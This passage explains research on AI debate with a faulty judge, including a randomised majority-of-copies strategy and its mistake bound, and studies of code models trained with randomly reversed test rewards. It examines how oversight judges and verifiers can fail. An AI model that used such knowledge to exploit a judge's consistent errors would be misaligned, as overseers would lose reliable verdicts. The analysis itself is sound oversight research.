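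Faults can also make verdicts completely uninformative. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the true answer is the same for every question, and each debater has two possible arguments. Three of the four combinations of arguments lead to the right verdict and the fourth leads to the wrong one, but which combination fails varies between questions. If cooperating debaters choose their arguments at random and answer with the majority of earlier verdicts, they can expect to make fewer than nine mistakes, however long the game lasts.

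Now suppose that each round has a one in three chance of being faulty, in which case the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters argue. The chance of a right verdict is then

2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

so the verdicts are no better than coin flips. In 300 rounds, about 100 verdicts are faulty, and the debaters can expect 150 mistakes whatever they do.

A learner can be this sensitive to a teacher's errors even when it sees the true answers. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that is told the right label after a mistake. For example, if the learner calls an animal a zebra because it resembles an earlier zebra, the teacher might reply that it is a horse because it has no stripes. When the teacher makes errors, the learner's error rate may never approach the teacher's. The explanations speed up learning when they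 are reliable, but they also make the learner depend on them.

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes in expectation. It runs 4k copies of the best strategy for a reliable judge and gives the copies' majority answer to each question. It then picks one copy at random, uses its arguments, and shows the verdict only to that copy.

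Since each faulty verdict reaches only one copy, at least 3k copies never receive one. Each of these copies makes at most d mistakes in the rounds where it is picked, so together they make at most 4kd mistakes in those rounds. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have received no faulty verdict. The random choice therefore picks one of these k or more copies at least a quarter of the time, so the expected number of wrong majorities is at most 4 × 4kd = 16kd.

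The debaters have to know a limit on the number of faults before they can choose the number of copies. The guarantee is also loose. With 100 faults and a dimension of 10, it allows 16,000 mistakes, so it gives no useful bound for a run of 10,000 rounds.

These are worst cases, and random faults can do much less harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a single model to write short programs, rewarding it based on test results. For a random share of problems, they reversed the results of all the model's attempts. With 20% of problems affected, the model's average score on new problems was within one percentage point of its score after training without reversals, although the margin of error allows for a loss of nearly three points.

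Reversing all the attempts at a problem pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. But when this happens 20% of the time, the other 80% more than makes up for it, and the average push is still

0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

times as strong as with clean results. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts instead, a rate of only 10% lowered scores by about two to four points, based on two training runs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, likewise conclude from 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

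The faults in the password game are so harmful because they always affect the one verdict that would settle the question. A judge that consistently misunderstood a particular kind of argument could make similar errors. Plesner and colleagues' random reversals don't model such consistent errors, so their results offer little reassurance about a judge that makes them.
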